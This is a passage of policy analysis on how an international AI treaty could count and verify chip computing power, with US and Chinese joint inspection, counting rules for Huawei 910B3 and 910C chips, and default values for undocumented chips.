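| Clock rate | Find the highest setting the chip accepts, and compare power draw with the declared maximum |

Clock speed is the weakest of these, because new firmware could raise the limit. Power draw helps, since a facility's cooling and electricity supply limit how far its operator can raise the clock speed.

Counting every core on the die, active or not, would make it pointless to hide cores in firmware. It would also penalise honest makers. A 910B3 would count as 369 TFLOPS instead of 295, and an H100 would count as 9% faster than it is. A compromise would be to exclude disabled cores only if the maker had cut their circuits permanently and inspectors could confirm this on sample chips.

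China is unlikely to accept the current US testing system, because the laboratories must have their headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. Joint testing would suit a treaty better. Under the draft agreement, a new international body would monitor chip factories and facilities, and US and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each large training run on site. The same teams could take chips at random from production lines and server racks, and each side could run its own test program while the other watched. MIRI cites START I as a precedent, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared measurements from their missile tests.

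The parties would also need fixed counting rules. The US definition of TPP is a useful start because it specifies how to count a multiply-accumulate, how to treat sparsity and which format to use. The definition needs a clearer statement about vector units, as the 910B3 shows. Stating that "chip" means the whole package would also help, since Huawei's software lists each half of a 910C as a processor.

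MIRI's summary contains no specific rule for chips without published specifications. The international body could update most technical definitions, so it could presumably assign a value to a new chip. But the United States and China could each veto its decisions, including any value for their own chips. A stricter provision might help, because it would require a facility to shut down if inspectors could not verify how its chips were being used. This would give the owner a reason to cooperate, but it would apply only to facilities already under monitoring.

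A default value could extend the same incentive to smaller sites. Like the US presumption for foundries, it would treat an undocumented chip as powerful until its maker showed otherwise. Inspectors could, for instance, measure the area of the compute dies and assume the H100's peak per square millimetre, about 1.2 TFLOPS. The 910C would then count as roughly 1,620 TFLOPS, more than twice its real peak, and an unmonitored site could hold only nine. Huawei could raise that to about 21 by declaring the true specification and submitting samples for testing. The default would need to rise as chips improve. Otherwise, a value based on a 2022 design would eventually be too low for new chips, and their makers would gain by publishing nothing.
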